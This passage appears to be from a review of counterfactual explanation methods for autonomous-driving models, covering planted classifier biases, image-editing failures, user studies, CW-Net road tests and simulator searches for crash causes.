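For the driving experiment, Zemni and colleagues deliberately built a fault into a classifier that predicts whether a car can turn right. They labelled every training photograph with a vehicle on the left as "cannot turn right", as well as scenes where a right turn really was impossible. From about 150 image pairs, GIFT generated 13 possible reasons for the "cannot turn right" output, including a wet road, pedestrians and a bright dashboard. Ten had correlation scores of 1.4% or less, and the researchers tested the other three by editing images.

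| Proposed reason for "cannot turn right" | Correlation score | Causal Concept Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | 7.7% | 51% |
| Dense traffic in the left lane | 10.3% | 45% |
| Dense traffic close to the car | 14.0% | 27% |

GIFT found the planted bias and measured a large effect for it. Ranking the three reasons by the effect of editing the images reversed their order by correlation, so correlation alone would have been misleading about which reason mattered most.

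However, the three effects overlap. Filling a street with traffic usually puts vehicles in the left lane too, so the left-lane bias may explain much of the 51% for dense traffic. Adding traffic everywhere except the left lane would separate these two effects. The ranking also doesn't identify which rule is a fault, so a person has to recognize that heavy traffic can be a good reason not to turn right and that a car in the left lane usually isn't.

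The result concerns one classifier with one strong bias, and weaker faults may need several edits at once. On a classifier of old and young faces, no single concept tested had an effect above 10.5%, but editing glasses, forehead wrinkles and wrinkles around the eyes together had an effect of 26.8%.

Zablocki and colleagues also mention that GIFT cannot reliably test some rules, because current image editors often do poorly on edits such as moving a particular car to the other side of a truck.

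### Edited camera images for driving planners

Two studies from 2026 made similar edits to front-camera images for models that plan a path. Gagvani and colleagues used their edits to probe their planner's internal features. They allowed ten kinds of edit, all to traffic lights, pedestrians or stop signs. A vision-language model proposed a permitted edit for 615 of 1,000 scenes. The most common proposals were turning green lights red (193 scenes), adding pedestrians (145), turning red lights green (95) and adding stop signs (46).

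The list of permitted edits filters the instructions before the editor draws the image, so it cannot filter out badly drawn images. In one reported failure, the editor put a stop sign in an odd place, distorted the scene and deleted parked cars. In another, it added a pedestrian on a pavement away from the car's path.

Some good edits also had little effect. In one scene, adding a clearly visible stop sign hardly shortened the planned path. A further experiment suggests a possible reason. The researchers ran the planner on 9,000 images, each with six combinations of route and recent motion, and measured how much of the variation in its internal features each input explained. The image alone accounted for 14.3%, its interactions with the other inputs for 18.5%, and route and motion for the remaining two thirds. Editing the image doesn't change the motion history, so a planner that relies on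 having driven steadily for the past four seconds may keep driving even if it has detected the sign.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SparseWAM*, tested a world-action model, which predicts how the scene will develop and plans the car's path at the same time. It compresses each camera image into 16 short lists of numbers. The researchers wanted to know whether this compressed version responds more to objects that matter for planning than to weather and light. They started from 400 daytime photographs with a vehicle 5 to 30 metres ahead and 400 with an open road, and made 400 image pairs for each of four edits:

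- removing the vehicle ahead
- inserting a pedestrian on the open road
- turning day into night
- adding heavy rain and a wet road

The sensitivity to an edit is $\|z'-z\|_2/\|z\|_2$, where $z$ is the compressed version of the original image and $z'$ is that of the edited one. The researchers averaged it separately over the two object edits and the two edits to light and weather, then divided the first average by the second. They did the same for three general-purpose image encoders.

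| Encoder | Object edits | Night and rain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseWAM | 0.736 | 0.520 | 1.41 |
| DINOv2 | 0.297 | 0.692 | 0.43 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.189 | 0.551 | 0.34 |
| Wan2.2 | 0.206 | 1.061 | 0.19 |

Of the four encoders, only SparseWAM's responded more to the objects than to a change from day to night. This is encouraging because removing a car changes far fewer pixels. But SparseWAM's encoder was also the only one trained on a driving task, so some advantage is unsurprising.

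Unlike the Causal Concept Effect, the measure uses the length of each change, so opposite changes can't cancel, but it also doesn't show whether a change leads to braking or acceleration. It describes the encoder, not the planned path. A high ratio may not always be desirable, because a careful driver slows down on a wet road.

In the study by Yang and colleagues, two annotators checked whether each edit was complete, whether the road, viewpoint and other road users had stayed the same, and whether the picture looked real. The annotators rejected 1.82% of the first attempts. The researchers then tried again or switched to another photograph until they had 400 valid pairs of each kind.

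### How edits fail

Other studies report far more failed edits. Tang and Law proposed five edits for each of 50 street scenes and gave the editor up to five attempts at each. A vision-language model accepted 177 of the 250 edits, or 71%. It judged all 73 rejected edits to be implausible versions of the requested change. Forty-five of them also showed no visible change at the target, and 25 changed something elsewhere in the image.

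Some of the rejected edits appeared in the wrong place. In Santiago, the editor was supposed to repaint a worn crossing but drew a new one in the foreground. In Abuja, it added shrubs to the wrong verge. If a driving-action classifier changed its prediction after the Santiago edit, that would be evidence about the effect of adding a crossing rather than repainting one.

In *TrafficImag*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested image and video generators on scenes from fixed roadside cameras. The best of four image editors removed a vehicle correctly in 90.0% of attempts but inserted one correctly in only 76.7%. An inserted vehicle has to match the lane, direction of travel, perspective and light, whereas removing one mostly requires filling the gap it leaves. The difference in success rates could distort a Causal Concept Effect, which combines additions and removals as if they worked equally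 well.

Video is harder, because the edited scene also has to develop correctly. Li and colleagues required each eight-second video to pass four checks, and human raters who did not know which model had made a video applied them:

- The first frame shows the requested change.
- The chosen vehicle follows a legal route and behaves as instructed.
- Road users give way and pass in the right order.
- Everyone else and the background stay as they were.

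The best generator passed all four checks in 55.0% of 60 attempts, although it passed each check individually in 72% to 88%. In the failed videos, removed vehicles reappeared, cars left the junction by illegal exits, and waiting vehicles set off for no reason. Many of these videos still looked smooth. Even when the researchers supplied a checked first frame and a checked plan for each vehicle, only 76.7% passed. A video generator that makes these errors would be a poor basis for testing how a planner responds to the removal of one car.

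The failure rates cannot be compared directly because the studies used different edits, cameras and criteria. Automatic checks may also miss many failures. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), an automatic validator reported that an editor had changed the background in 92.5% of a set of bird photographs. Separate detectors trained to recognize the backgrounds found the requested background in only 53% of the edits the procedure had accepted.

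Failed edits that leave the picture unchanged reduce the measured effect in proportion to how often they occur. An edit that flips 40% of outputs when it works appears to flip 28% if it works in 70% of the scenes. Failed edits that change something else can make the measured effect too large or too small.

Discarding the failed edits solves this only if they are spread evenly over the scenes. Suppose that adding a pedestrian would flip the classifier's output in 20% of 70 daytime scenes and 60% of 30 night scenes, or 32% overall. If the editor succeeds in 60 of the daytime scenes and 10 of the night scenes, and 18 of these 70 outputs flip, the engineer measures 26% instead of 32%. The measured rate is too low because the night scenes were both harder to edit and more likely to flip. Yang and colleagues take a similar risk when they replace photographs that are difficult to edit. Publishing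 the rejection rate for each type of scene would show how serious the problem is.

### Comparable tests of object detectors

*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tested detectors that look for whatever a text prompt names. The researchers added generated images of unusual objects to street photographs, and every detector missed some of them, as well as some real objects. An object's position seemed to matter more than what it was. When the researchers placed the same kind of object at random points on the road, the misses clustered in particular regions of the picture, a pattern that a single edited photograph could not have revealed. They suggest testing whether the detectors also miss real objects placed in those regions.

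*AUTHENTICATION* (2025) used a diffusion model to generate road scenes that might confuse a detector, and 6.58% of them did. The detector missed the main object, mislabeled it, or reported nonexistent objects. Some of the generated scenes contained uneven road markings or unnatural text. The scenes that caused errors were about as similar to the starting image as the others, which the researchers take as evidence that they were not especially unrealistic. But the generated scenes differ from one another in many ways, so the failure rate does not show which feature confused the detector.

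For vehicle detectors that work on aerial images, *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) shows edits that failed to remove every vehicle or to turn a sunny sky cloudy. In one picture, an edit to the weather also moved and recoloured the vehicles. If researchers scored a detector on such a picture using the vehicles' original positions, it would seem to miss vehicles it had found, and an engineer might blame the weather for the errors.

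Object detectors can also be used to check edits. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) inserts pedestrians and cars into the path of driving models to test whether they react. To find out whether poor image editing could explain the models' failures, the researchers ran a separate object detector on 51,118 edited images in which the object was visible to the front camera. They counted an object as found only if the detector located it in the edited image and detected nothing of that type in the same place in the original. The detector found 99.3% of the objects, with slightly lower rates for distant ones. This shows that the inserted objects were recognizable, but a driving model might still react differently to a pasted car than to a real one, so the researchers also tested the models on scenes with real stationary vehicles.

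## Studies of what people learn from counterfactual images

A counterfactual image can be realistic, minimal and faithful without teaching the viewer anything. Researchers often test what people learn by measuring simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's output on new inputs. They use this as a measure of how well the person understands the model.

Engineers and safety reviewers need this kind of understanding because they can't run a classifier on every scene it will have to handle. They choose which conditions to test and which roads to exclude based on where they expect it to fail. Someone who has compared the red-light photograph with its green-light version might suspect that the classifier will also output "move forward" when the light is green but a lorry blocks the lane, and would then test that case, which a reviewer who expected "stop" might never try.

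A fair test of whether explanations help people predict a classifier's answers needs many photographs that the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier is right 95% of the time, anyone who can drive will score about 95% by judging the scenes correctly and ignoring the explanations.

### A planted flaw in a "turn right" classifier

Zemni and colleagues tested OCTET, their method for moving and restyling objects in images, on 40 volunteers. They had trained the classifier used in the study to treat cars on the left as a reason not to turn right. In the first phase, everyone saw 16 photographs with the classifier's outputs, and half of the volunteers also saw a counterfactual image for each. In the second phase, everyone guessed the outputs for 12 new photographs without any explanations. The classifier was wrong on half of the photographs in each phase, so a participant who always gave the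 correct driving answer would have scored 50%.

Across 12 photographs, the group with explanations correctly predicted 70% of the classifier's outputs and the control group 52.5%. A difference this large would be very unlikely if the explanations had no effect (p = 0.0028). When asked to describe the classifier's behaviour in their own words, 65% of the group with explanations used the word "left", compared with nobody in the control group.

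Counting the answers that contain the word "left" is a crude measure, but Zemni and colleagues published all the answers, so anyone can check it. In all 13 answers that contain it, the word refers to vehicles on the left, though not all 13 people recognized a fault. One listed vehicles on either side as an influence and complained only that the model ignored the space on the right. Another came close to a diagnosis, asking whether the researchers had mirrored training images without changing the labels. The count may also slightly understate what the control group noticed. One of its members saw that a dense row of parked cars led to "can't turn right" even when the right lane was free, but did not write "left".

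Each group had only 20 people, so the share who would find this flaw could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. The volunteers were familiar with deep learning, and the study covered one model with one strong flaw. The flaw also suited the method, because it concerned the position of cars, which OCTET can change. The same test with a flaw that OCTET cannot depict, such as a response to image compression, might have shown no benefit.

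The control group also saw only 16 pictures with known outputs, while the other group saw 32, counting the counterfactual images. Some of the gain may have come simply from seeing more examples. Giving the control group 16 more real photographs with their outputs would have tested this.

Seven people studied 16 explanations, and none of them mentioned the left side. Zemni and colleagues take this as evidence against benchmarks that use a second network to check whether the edited images reveal a bias, since people can miss information that is in the images.

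### Counterfactual images made by people

Most search methods look for small changes, partly on the assumption that people find them plausible and easy to understand. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption by asking people to make counterfactual images themselves. They used 50 handwritten digits and 30 doodles that a network had misclassified. Participants learned the network's label and the correct one, then edited the picture with a digital pen and eraser to help the network label it correctly. Forty-two computer science students edited the digits, and five edited the doodles in a pilot study.

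The researchers ran four algorithms on the same pictures. One was the method of Wachter and colleagues, two others also favoured typical-looking images, and the fourth, Revise, searched a generator's latent space. On the digits, people made larger changes than every algorithm except Revise. Half of the students were told to make the smallest possible changes. They made smaller changes than the other half, but still far larger ones than the algorithms that look for minimal edits.

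People's edited digits also fell more clearly within the target class, with an average network score of 0.94 for that class, compared with 0.33 to 0.66 for the algorithms' versions. The researchers averaged the scores over many runs with random parts of the network switched off. By a measure based on the network's gradients, people's edits were also closer to prototypes, the most typical examples of the class. When the network had labelled a helicopter as a mushroom, people drew rotor blades on it. The algorithms changed a few pixels almost invisibly or found no counterfactual.

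The researchers averaged all participants' edits of each picture before making these comparisons. Averaging cannot explain why people's changes were larger, because the averaged edit is never further from the original than the individual edits are on average. But it may have made people's changes look more typical by evening out individual quirks.

Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer explanations based on prototypes to minimal edits. But the experiment measured what people drew and did not test which explanations they would learn from. Participants could not see how the network responded to their edits, so they did not know where its decision boundary was, and a large, unmistakable change was the safest way to get the right label. The target was also always the correct class, which they could easily picture.

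The result is a good argument against measuring minimality in pixels. People see rotor blades as one change, however many pixels they cover. OCTET's distance is closer to this way of counting because it adds up changes object by object. The result is a weaker argument against minimality itself. A typical "move forward" scene might have a green light and an empty lane. If the search turned the red-light photograph into that scene, nobody would discover that the green light was enough to flip the output with a stopped car still in the way. A series of images that starts near the boundary and ends with a typical example, like those of Progressive Exaggeration, could show both a small change that flips the output and a typical scene.

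People comparing finished counterfactuals do not always prefer the closest one. In a pilot study with 20 crowd workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that people preferred the closest counterfactual in only 63.81% of cases. The full study concerned credit applications, where an applicant has to carry out the change and may find some changes much harder than others. An engineer who only wants to understand a classifier does not need to consider how hard a change would be to carry out.

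### Trials with small or no gains

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, gave their control group as many images as the other groups. They registered their hypotheses and main statistical tests before recruiting 240 people. The images showed two kinds of invented animal that were built from blocks and differed in the position of their legs. The researchers also planted biases in the animals' colour and the shape of the blocks.

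One group saw counterfactual images, and the control group saw a grid of 50 ordinary images sorted by the classifier's score. Participants then judged whether each of five features was relevant to the classifier. After exclusions, 62 people remained in the counterfactual group and 71 in the control group. The table shows the share of correct answers in each group.

| Feature | Correct answer | Image grid | Counterfactual images |
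|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | relevant | 85.9% | 100.0% |
| Colour | relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| Block shape | relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| Background | irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% |
| Posture | irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% |

The overall difference was not significant (p = 0.44). The counterfactual images helped people recognize the importance of leg position and colour, but misled some about the background. These three differences were significant, although the comparison by feature was not preregistered. A third group, which saw highlighted concepts, got only 32% right.

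The counterfactual images had slightly different background colours from the originals, and 12 people concluded that the background mattered. The researchers made the images by running the classifier, an invertible network, backwards, so the colour differences did not come from an external generator. The 12 people were not entirely wrong, because changing only the background flipped 2.6% of outputs, though in no consistent direction, compared with 3.9% for block shape.

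In *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits*, Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2021) studied a model that answers questions about photographs. Participants saw its answer for one image and, in most groups, two further examples. They then predicted whether it would answer the same question correctly for a new image. Each edited example had one region removed and filled in. The region mattered for the question in one example but not in the other. Either records of where people had looked or the model's own attention values determined which regions to remove.

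| Examples | Correct predictions when the model was right | When it was wrong | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 45.6% | 58.0% |
| Random images and questions | 78.3% | 46.3% | 62.3% |
| Edits guided by people's attention | 73.1% | 54.5% | 63.8% |
| Edits guided by the model's attention | 77.2% | 42.8% | 60.0% |
| Real images with a different answer | 85.9% | 43.8% | 64.9% |

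Random examples produced most of the average gain, which supports the suspicion that extra examples explain part of OCTET's result. The column for wrong answers matters most for safety, and only the edits guided by people's attention clearly helped there. The real images had the best average because they made people better at predicting when the classifier would succeed. Fully automatic edits, which are the easiest to produce in large numbers, did worse on average than random examples.

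The same researchers also set an easier task, predicting whether removing another region from the same image would change the model's answer. Counterfactual examples raised accuracy on this task from 61.3% to 67.0%. People seem to learn more about the model's behaviour on the image they are shown than on other images, as one would expect from a local explanation.

Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant Irrelevance*, asked 131 people to predict whether a classifier would label a shoe as an ankle boot or a sneaker. Unlike in the OCTET study, participants could look at the explanations while predicting. Those who saw only counterfactual images did not do significantly better than those who saw no explanation. People did better with images that changed irrelevant features, such as the shoe's colour, as much as possible without changing the classifier's output. Those who saw both kinds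 outperformed those who saw only counterfactual images by 0.69 standard deviations.

For the red-light photograph, such an image might show different buildings, weather and parked cars while the output stays "stop". These images could correct participants' mistake about the background in the study by Sixt and colleagues, because they show which changes make no difference.

Counterfactual images compare more favourably with heat maps. In *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022), people without medical training understood an X-ray classifier better with counterfactual images than with highlighted regions. This does not show that either kind of explanation is better than a set of plain examples.

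Other trials with images are hard to interpret. Delaney and colleagues review a test by Goyal and colleagues in which accuracy was 77.8% with counterfactual regions and 71.1% without explanations. With only 26 participants, the difference was not significant. In a doodle experiment with 1,150 people, examples from the same class improved people's understanding of the system, but examples from other classes did not. A third study reported large gains but had only two experts for each method.

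Recent evidence from outside image classification is also mixed. Röber, Festor and colleagues (2026) compared explanations that give a single changed input, as a counterfactual image does, with explanations that give a range of values leading to the other output. Only the ranges significantly improved understanding and trust.

### When explanations only persuade

Many user studies evaluate the counterfactual images without testing whether people can use them to predict what the classifier will do. A reviewer could find every image convincing and still be unable to say when the classifier will fail. In *DiG-IN* (2023), 30 participants compared counterfactual images from two methods side by side, after the researchers excluded cases in which either method failed to reach a score of 0.8. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for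 retinal imaging* (2025), specialists tried to tell edited eye scans from real ones and mostly could not.

Satisfaction ratings cannot replace a test of people's predictions. In the shoe experiment, people rated their satisfaction with counterfactual images at 3.54 out of 5, images with irrelevant changes at 3.65 and the combination at 3.58. These ratings did not differ significantly, but the groups did differ in how well they could predict the classifier. Delaney and colleagues also describe a trial with a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin. Counterfactual explanations did not improve people's predictions, and people followed the app's advice even when it was wrong.

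People who find a flaw in a model may not act on it. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, participants said a model was fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. The OCTET study did not ask participants whether they would approve the classifier, so those who identified the left-hand flaw might still have approved it.

Counterfactual images helped most when something people would not have suspected strongly influenced the classifier, such as a car on the left preventing a right turn. They helped less when ordinary examples already showed the pattern, and they misled people when the edit also changed something else. An engineer can check which of these applies by writing down predictions of the classifier's outputs for new photographs, including some it gets wrong, before looking at the outputs. For comparison, a colleague can make the same predictions after seeing the same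 number of ordinary photographs with their outputs, but no edited ones.

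## Tests in simulators and on real vehicles

Editing a photograph can change only the outputs of the models that process it. If an engineer instead removes a real traffic cone from a road, the camera records a different image, and the lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, receives different reflections. The perception model may then detect different objects, the planner may produce a different path, and the car may move differently, which changes what its sensors record next.

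Some changes in a classifier's output matter less when a car is driving than they seem to in a single image. Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second and its camera takes 10 pictures a second. If a red gleam on a building changes the output to "stop" in one picture, the error lasts for about a metre of road, and the car may not visibly react. If the gleam stays in view for three seconds, the error lasts for 30 metres. A small effect can also grow as the car drives, because an object that shifts the car's path slightly can lead to a collision long after the car has passed that object.

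### A traffic cone, a cyclist and CW-Net

In September 2026, Eoin Kenny and colleagues at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional published road tests of CW-Net in *Nature*. CW-Net is a module that engineers insert into the middle of a trained planner. According to Zewe, it translates the planner's internal activity into named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", which the last part of the planner has to use to choose a path. The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled driving scenes and designed it to imitate the decisions of existing planners.

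The planner works from a symbolic description of the scene rather than camera images. Other parts of the system produce this description by turning sensor data into objects. CW-Net's explanations are concepts that the researchers chose in advance, so the method produces no counterfactual images. The study's counterfactual test was carried out physically.

Tomov, one of the paper's two senior authors and a Motional employee, describes that test in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026). The car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. But CW-Net's display indicated a stopped vehicle ahead, although there wasn't one. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped.

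The cone was therefore not necessary for the stop. It could still have been sufficient, just as a red light and a stopped car can each be enough for a classifier to output "stop". To test this, the researchers could have placed the cone on a stretch of road where the car normally did not stop. Removing the cone ruled out the driver's explanation but did not confirm the one on the display. The researchers could have tested that explanation more directly by suppressing the stopped-vehicle concept inside the planner and seeing whether the car kept going.

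The number of repetitions matters too, because a real car does not behave identically on every approach. Suppose the car stops on 80% of approaches with the cone and 20% without it. A single stop after the cone's removal would then have a 20% chance, so it would be weak evidence that the cone has no effect. Five stops in five approaches would have a chance of only 0.03%.

In another test, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist. The driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist, but CW-Net's display showed that it wasn't. According to Tomov, the car had detected the cyclist properly, but the planner did not use the detection in its decisions. Zewe writes that the model was not properly configured to detect the cyclist and chose a path that would have caused a collision. Both say that a separate emergency system stopped the car. After seeing the explanation, the driver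 became more cautious around the cyclist.

This case shows a weakness of judging a planner by what the car does. If the researchers had removed the cyclist and the car had driven on, they could have correctly concluded that the cyclist caused the stop, but they might have wrongly attributed the stop to the planner. The researchers also ran CW-Net on the car through *Lab2Car*, a program that turns an experimental planner's rough path into a safe and comfortable one that the vehicle can follow. The car's movements therefore depended on the planner, this program and the emergency system. An engineer has to record the output of each to find out which of them responded to an object.

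Tomov calls the explanations causally faithful because the planner acts only on the displayed concepts. This is an advantage over a written reason that a model produces separately from its decision. However, the claim applies only to the planner with CW-Net inside it. The original planner might choose the same path for a different reason, and the same problem arises when a retrained classifier stands in for the original. The concept names can also mislead, since "approaching stopped vehicle" was active when there was no such vehicle.

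The researchers also ran larger online studies with non-experts, using driving situations recorded in Las Vegas. Zewe reports that the explanations significantly improved participants' predictions of what the car would do. The evidence from the real car is thinner, coming from an experienced safety driver and an earlier experimental planner that, according to Tomov, had notable gaps. According to The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the researchers also acknowledge that they tested few scenarios and one type of planner, and that drivers need time to read the concept probabilities.

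### Searching for the causes of simulated crashes

On a test track, researchers can remove a few objects and repeat the drive a few times. In a simulator, they can try thousands of combinations, including ones that end in a crash. King's College London's *Driverless cars are on the rise* (June 2026) announced algorithms that may be able to explain why some self-driving cars crash. The announcement is based on *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026). The paper's evidence is 32 crashes in LiteRacer, a simple simulator in which a neural network steers a car around circular obstacles using lidar scans.

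For each crash, the researchers looked for the smallest set of obstacles that would reproduce it with all the others removed. They counted two crashes as the same if the car hit the same obstacle. Recording only "crash" or "no crash" would have missed a change in one example, where the car still crashed after they removed an obstacle but hit a different obstacle than before. Comparing the car's exact path would have been too strict, because almost any edit shifts the path slightly. They also excluded obstacles that the car had not yet sensed when it crashed.

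Testing every combination of obstacles quickly requires many runs, since 10 obstacles have 1,024 subsets. The faster search starts with a sample of runs in which random obstacles are missing and uses them to estimate each obstacle's responsibility. Responsibility is 1 if removing that obstacle alone changes the crash, 1/2 if one other obstacle must also be removed, and so on. The search then rebuilds the scene, adding the most responsible obstacles first, until the original crash recurs. An optional last step looks for a smaller set of the added obstacles that still reproduces the crash.

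Each row of the table gives medians for eight crashes. The fast search used 100 sample runs without the last step and 200 with it.

| Obstacles on the track | Smallest set | Runs, all combinations | Runs, fast search with last step | Runs, fast search without it | Set found without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 237 | 105 | 5 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 342 | 105 | 5.5 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 335 | 109 | 9 |
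| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 399 | 109 | 9.5 |

With the last step, the fast search found a smallest set of obstacles for every crash. King's College London describes the saving as "orders of magnitude", but the largest saving in the table is about tenfold, from a version that included 9.5 of 15 obstacles in its explanation when 3 were enough. For explanations as good as those from trying every combination, the saving with 15 obstacles was about threefold. With 6 or 9 obstacles, trying every combination took fewer runs than the 200-sample search.

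Yaacov and colleagues adapted the search to find necessary causes, the sets of obstacles whose removal changes the outcome, because an engineer who can reproduce a crash does not necessarily know how to prevent it. They generated 1,500 crashes on 15 track layouts in LiteRacer and MetaDrive, a more detailed driving simulator. Each scene had 15 to 19 obstacles, and the car sensed all of them. They did not let the search remove the obstacle the car had hit, because that answer would have been trivial.

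Estimating responsibility reduced the average number of runs in every setting. The number fell from 447 to 97 on one LiteRacer track, but only from 340 to 324 on one MetaDrive track. A method's performance in a simple simulator is therefore a poor guide to its performance in a more detailed one, and an even poorer guide to its performance on a road. Removing a necessary cause prevents the original crash, but the car may then hit something else.

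The researchers then used these causes to look for a nearby version of each scene in which the car did not fail. They allowed 400 runs per scene, using a third to find necessary causes and the rest to try moving only the obstacles in those causes. They compared this method with moving obstacles at random and with DeCaF, which learns a model of the car's behaviour from earlier runs. In LiteRacer, both their method and random movement always succeeded. In MetaDrive, no method always succeeded, but theirs succeeded most often. Its solutions were also closer to the original scene than DeCaF's in 74 of 75 settings.

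This applies the standard objective for counterfactual explanations to a drive. The search changes obstacle positions instead of pixel values, so a person can read the result directly.

Removing an obstacle is a drastic change, however, and the search for causes treats all removals as equal. Suppose moving obstacle 3 sideways by 5% of the track's width would prevent a crash, while obstacle 1 would have to move by 40%. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, add distance to the definitions of cause and responsibility to account for the size of the necessary change. They report that the new definitions guided the search better than the older ones in experiments with two driving simulators.

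### Making a safe scene dangerous

Unlike other road users, the obstacles in these simulations stand still and do not react. *CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) starts from recorded traffic that passed without a collision and changes the behaviour of one road user. In one recording, a car on a side road waits until the car under test has passed, but in the counterfactual version it pulls out without waiting.

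The method has four steps:

1. Find the road user whose present behaviour does most to prevent a collision.
2. Give a diffusion model three seconds of recorded movement, from which it generates future paths for everyone.
3. While the model removes noise from these paths, steer the chosen road user towards the point where its path meets that of the car under test. The others respond as the model has learned from real traffic.
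4. Generate 16 versions and keep the most dangerous.

For crossing paths, the first step uses the score

$$s = \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{\Delta t + 0.5},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the relative speed and $\Delta t$ is the difference between the two arrival times at the crossing point. A vehicle with a relative speed of 10 metres per second and a time difference of 1.5 seconds scores 5. One with 12 metres per second and 5.5 seconds scores 2. The method would choose the first, because a small delay is all that separates it from the car under test.

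The steering then reduces that delay. From the halfway point of noise removal, the target delay is the original delay multiplied by $1-p$, where $p$ rises to 1 as the noise disappears. A two-second delay becomes one second at $p=0.5$ and zero at the end. When the researchers switched this part off, the collision rate in their component tests fell from 11.0% to 7.5%.

The full method was tested on 100 scenes from nuScenes, a collection of recorded traffic. The table shows averages for simulations lasting 8 to 10 seconds. The path difference is the average distance between the simulated and recorded positions.

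| Method | Collision rate | Path difference (metres) | Hard braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 15.3% | 2.72 | 0.1% |
| CCDiff | 12.3% | 2.09 | 1.5% |
| CounterScene | 22.7% | 1.88 | 1.8% |

Jing and colleagues highlight the rise from 12.3% to 22.7%, but STRIVE had already reached 15.3%, though it departed further from the recordings. CounterScene and CCDiff had the same collision rate after seven seconds (40.2%) on a second dataset, nuPlan, where CounterScene again stayed closer to the recorded paths.

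All the methods produced several versions of each scene, and the researchers scored the most dangerous one, so these rates do not estimate how often a car would crash if another driver failed to wait. If the 16 versions were independent and equally risky, a collision rate of 1.6% per version would produce at least one collision in 22.7% of scenes. The low rate of hard braking suggests that the car under test seldom made an emergency stop before a collision. A real car with a separate emergency system, like the one that stopped for the cyclist, might have avoided some of these crashes.

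In a separate comparison, choosing the road user by the researchers' selection rule rather than at random made the scenes more realistic but hardly more dangerous. The path difference fell from 1.02 to 0.72 metres, while the collision rate rose from 10.0% to 11.0%.

A CounterScene simulation is also not quite a causal counterfactual in Pearl's sense. It keeps three seconds of the original scene, but the other drivers then behave like typical drivers in the training data, who may react differently from the actual drivers. The simulations represent traffic as positions seen from above and contain no camera images, so they can show that a planner handles a late cut-in badly, but not that a perception model would fail to detect the car.

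### Removing one object in three ways

Someone who suspects that a cone makes a car stop can remove it from a photograph, a simulation or the road.

| Where the cone is removed | What can respond | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | the models that read the image | the rest of a real scene can stay the same | the editor may leave traces or change something else |
| Simulator | simulated sensors, planner, vehicle and traffic | exact repetition, many combinations, harmless crashes | every response depends on the simulator's assumptions |
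| Test track | the real sensors, software and vehicle | no artificial image or simulated physics | few runs, with varying light, speed and position |

Editing a photograph is the best way to isolate an effect on a perception model. But even if the classifier's output does not change, the cone may still affect the car through the lidar. Editing a photograph would have had no direct effect on Motional's planner, because the planner received a list of objects.

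In the simulators used by Elimelech, Yaacov and their colleagues, the same scene always leads to the same drive, so one run per combination is enough. This makes it practical to find causes that only have an effect together, which removing one at a time would miss. The results apply only to the simulated car, but an engineer could use them to choose the two or three combinations worth testing on a track.

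Developers of self-driving cars already combine road and simulator evidence in a similar way. When a safety driver takes over, the developers use the recording of the real situation to simulate what the car would have done without the driver, because it would not have been safe to find out on the road.

### The gap between synthetic and real images

Simulators can also supply pairs of pictures that differ in exactly one feature for work on perception models. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) uses the driving simulator CARLA to create such pairs because no existing data set offered them for traffic scenes. This avoids the errors of image editors, which can delete parked cars or move a crossing when they change something else. However, a perception model trained on photographs may respond differently to rendered pictures than to photographs.

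The detector check in *ReactBench-AD* showed that inserted pedestrians and cars were recognizable, but it did not show whether a planner brakes for them as it would for real ones. Neither the crash searches in LiteRacer nor CounterScene can answer that question, because the car in LiteRacer steers by lidar and CounterScene uses no sensor data.

What an engineer needs to know is whether the same change in the scene has the same effect on the model in real and synthetic images. Let $f$ be the score for "stop", $x$ an image with an object and $x'$ the matching image without it. The gap in the effect is

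$$g = \big[f(x'_{\text{syn}})-f(x_{\text{syn}})\big]-\big[f(x'_{\text{real}})-f(x_{\text{real}})\big].$$

In a hypothetical example, an engineer photographs a track with and without a cone, edits the cone out of the first photograph, and rebuilds both scenes in a simulator.

| Images | With cone | Without cone | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| Edited photograph | 0.80 | 0.45 | −0.35 |
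| Simulator | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.50 |

The simulator's pictures lower every score by 0.20 but give the right effect for the cone, so $g$ is zero. The edited photograph looks more like the real one but gives the wrong effect, with $g = 0.15$, perhaps because the editor left a shadow on the road. If the classifier outputs "stop" above 0.50, its output changes in all three cases, so the flip rate would not show the difference.

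A realism score such as FID would not reveal it either. Measuring $g$ requires real pairs, which are easy to collect for a cone or a parked car on a closed track. Rain is harder, because the light and the traffic usually change before the road is wet. For a pedestrian stepping out in front of a moving car, researchers would have to use a dummy, and the perception model may respond differently to a dummy than to a person.

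## What counterfactual evidence can contribute to a safety case

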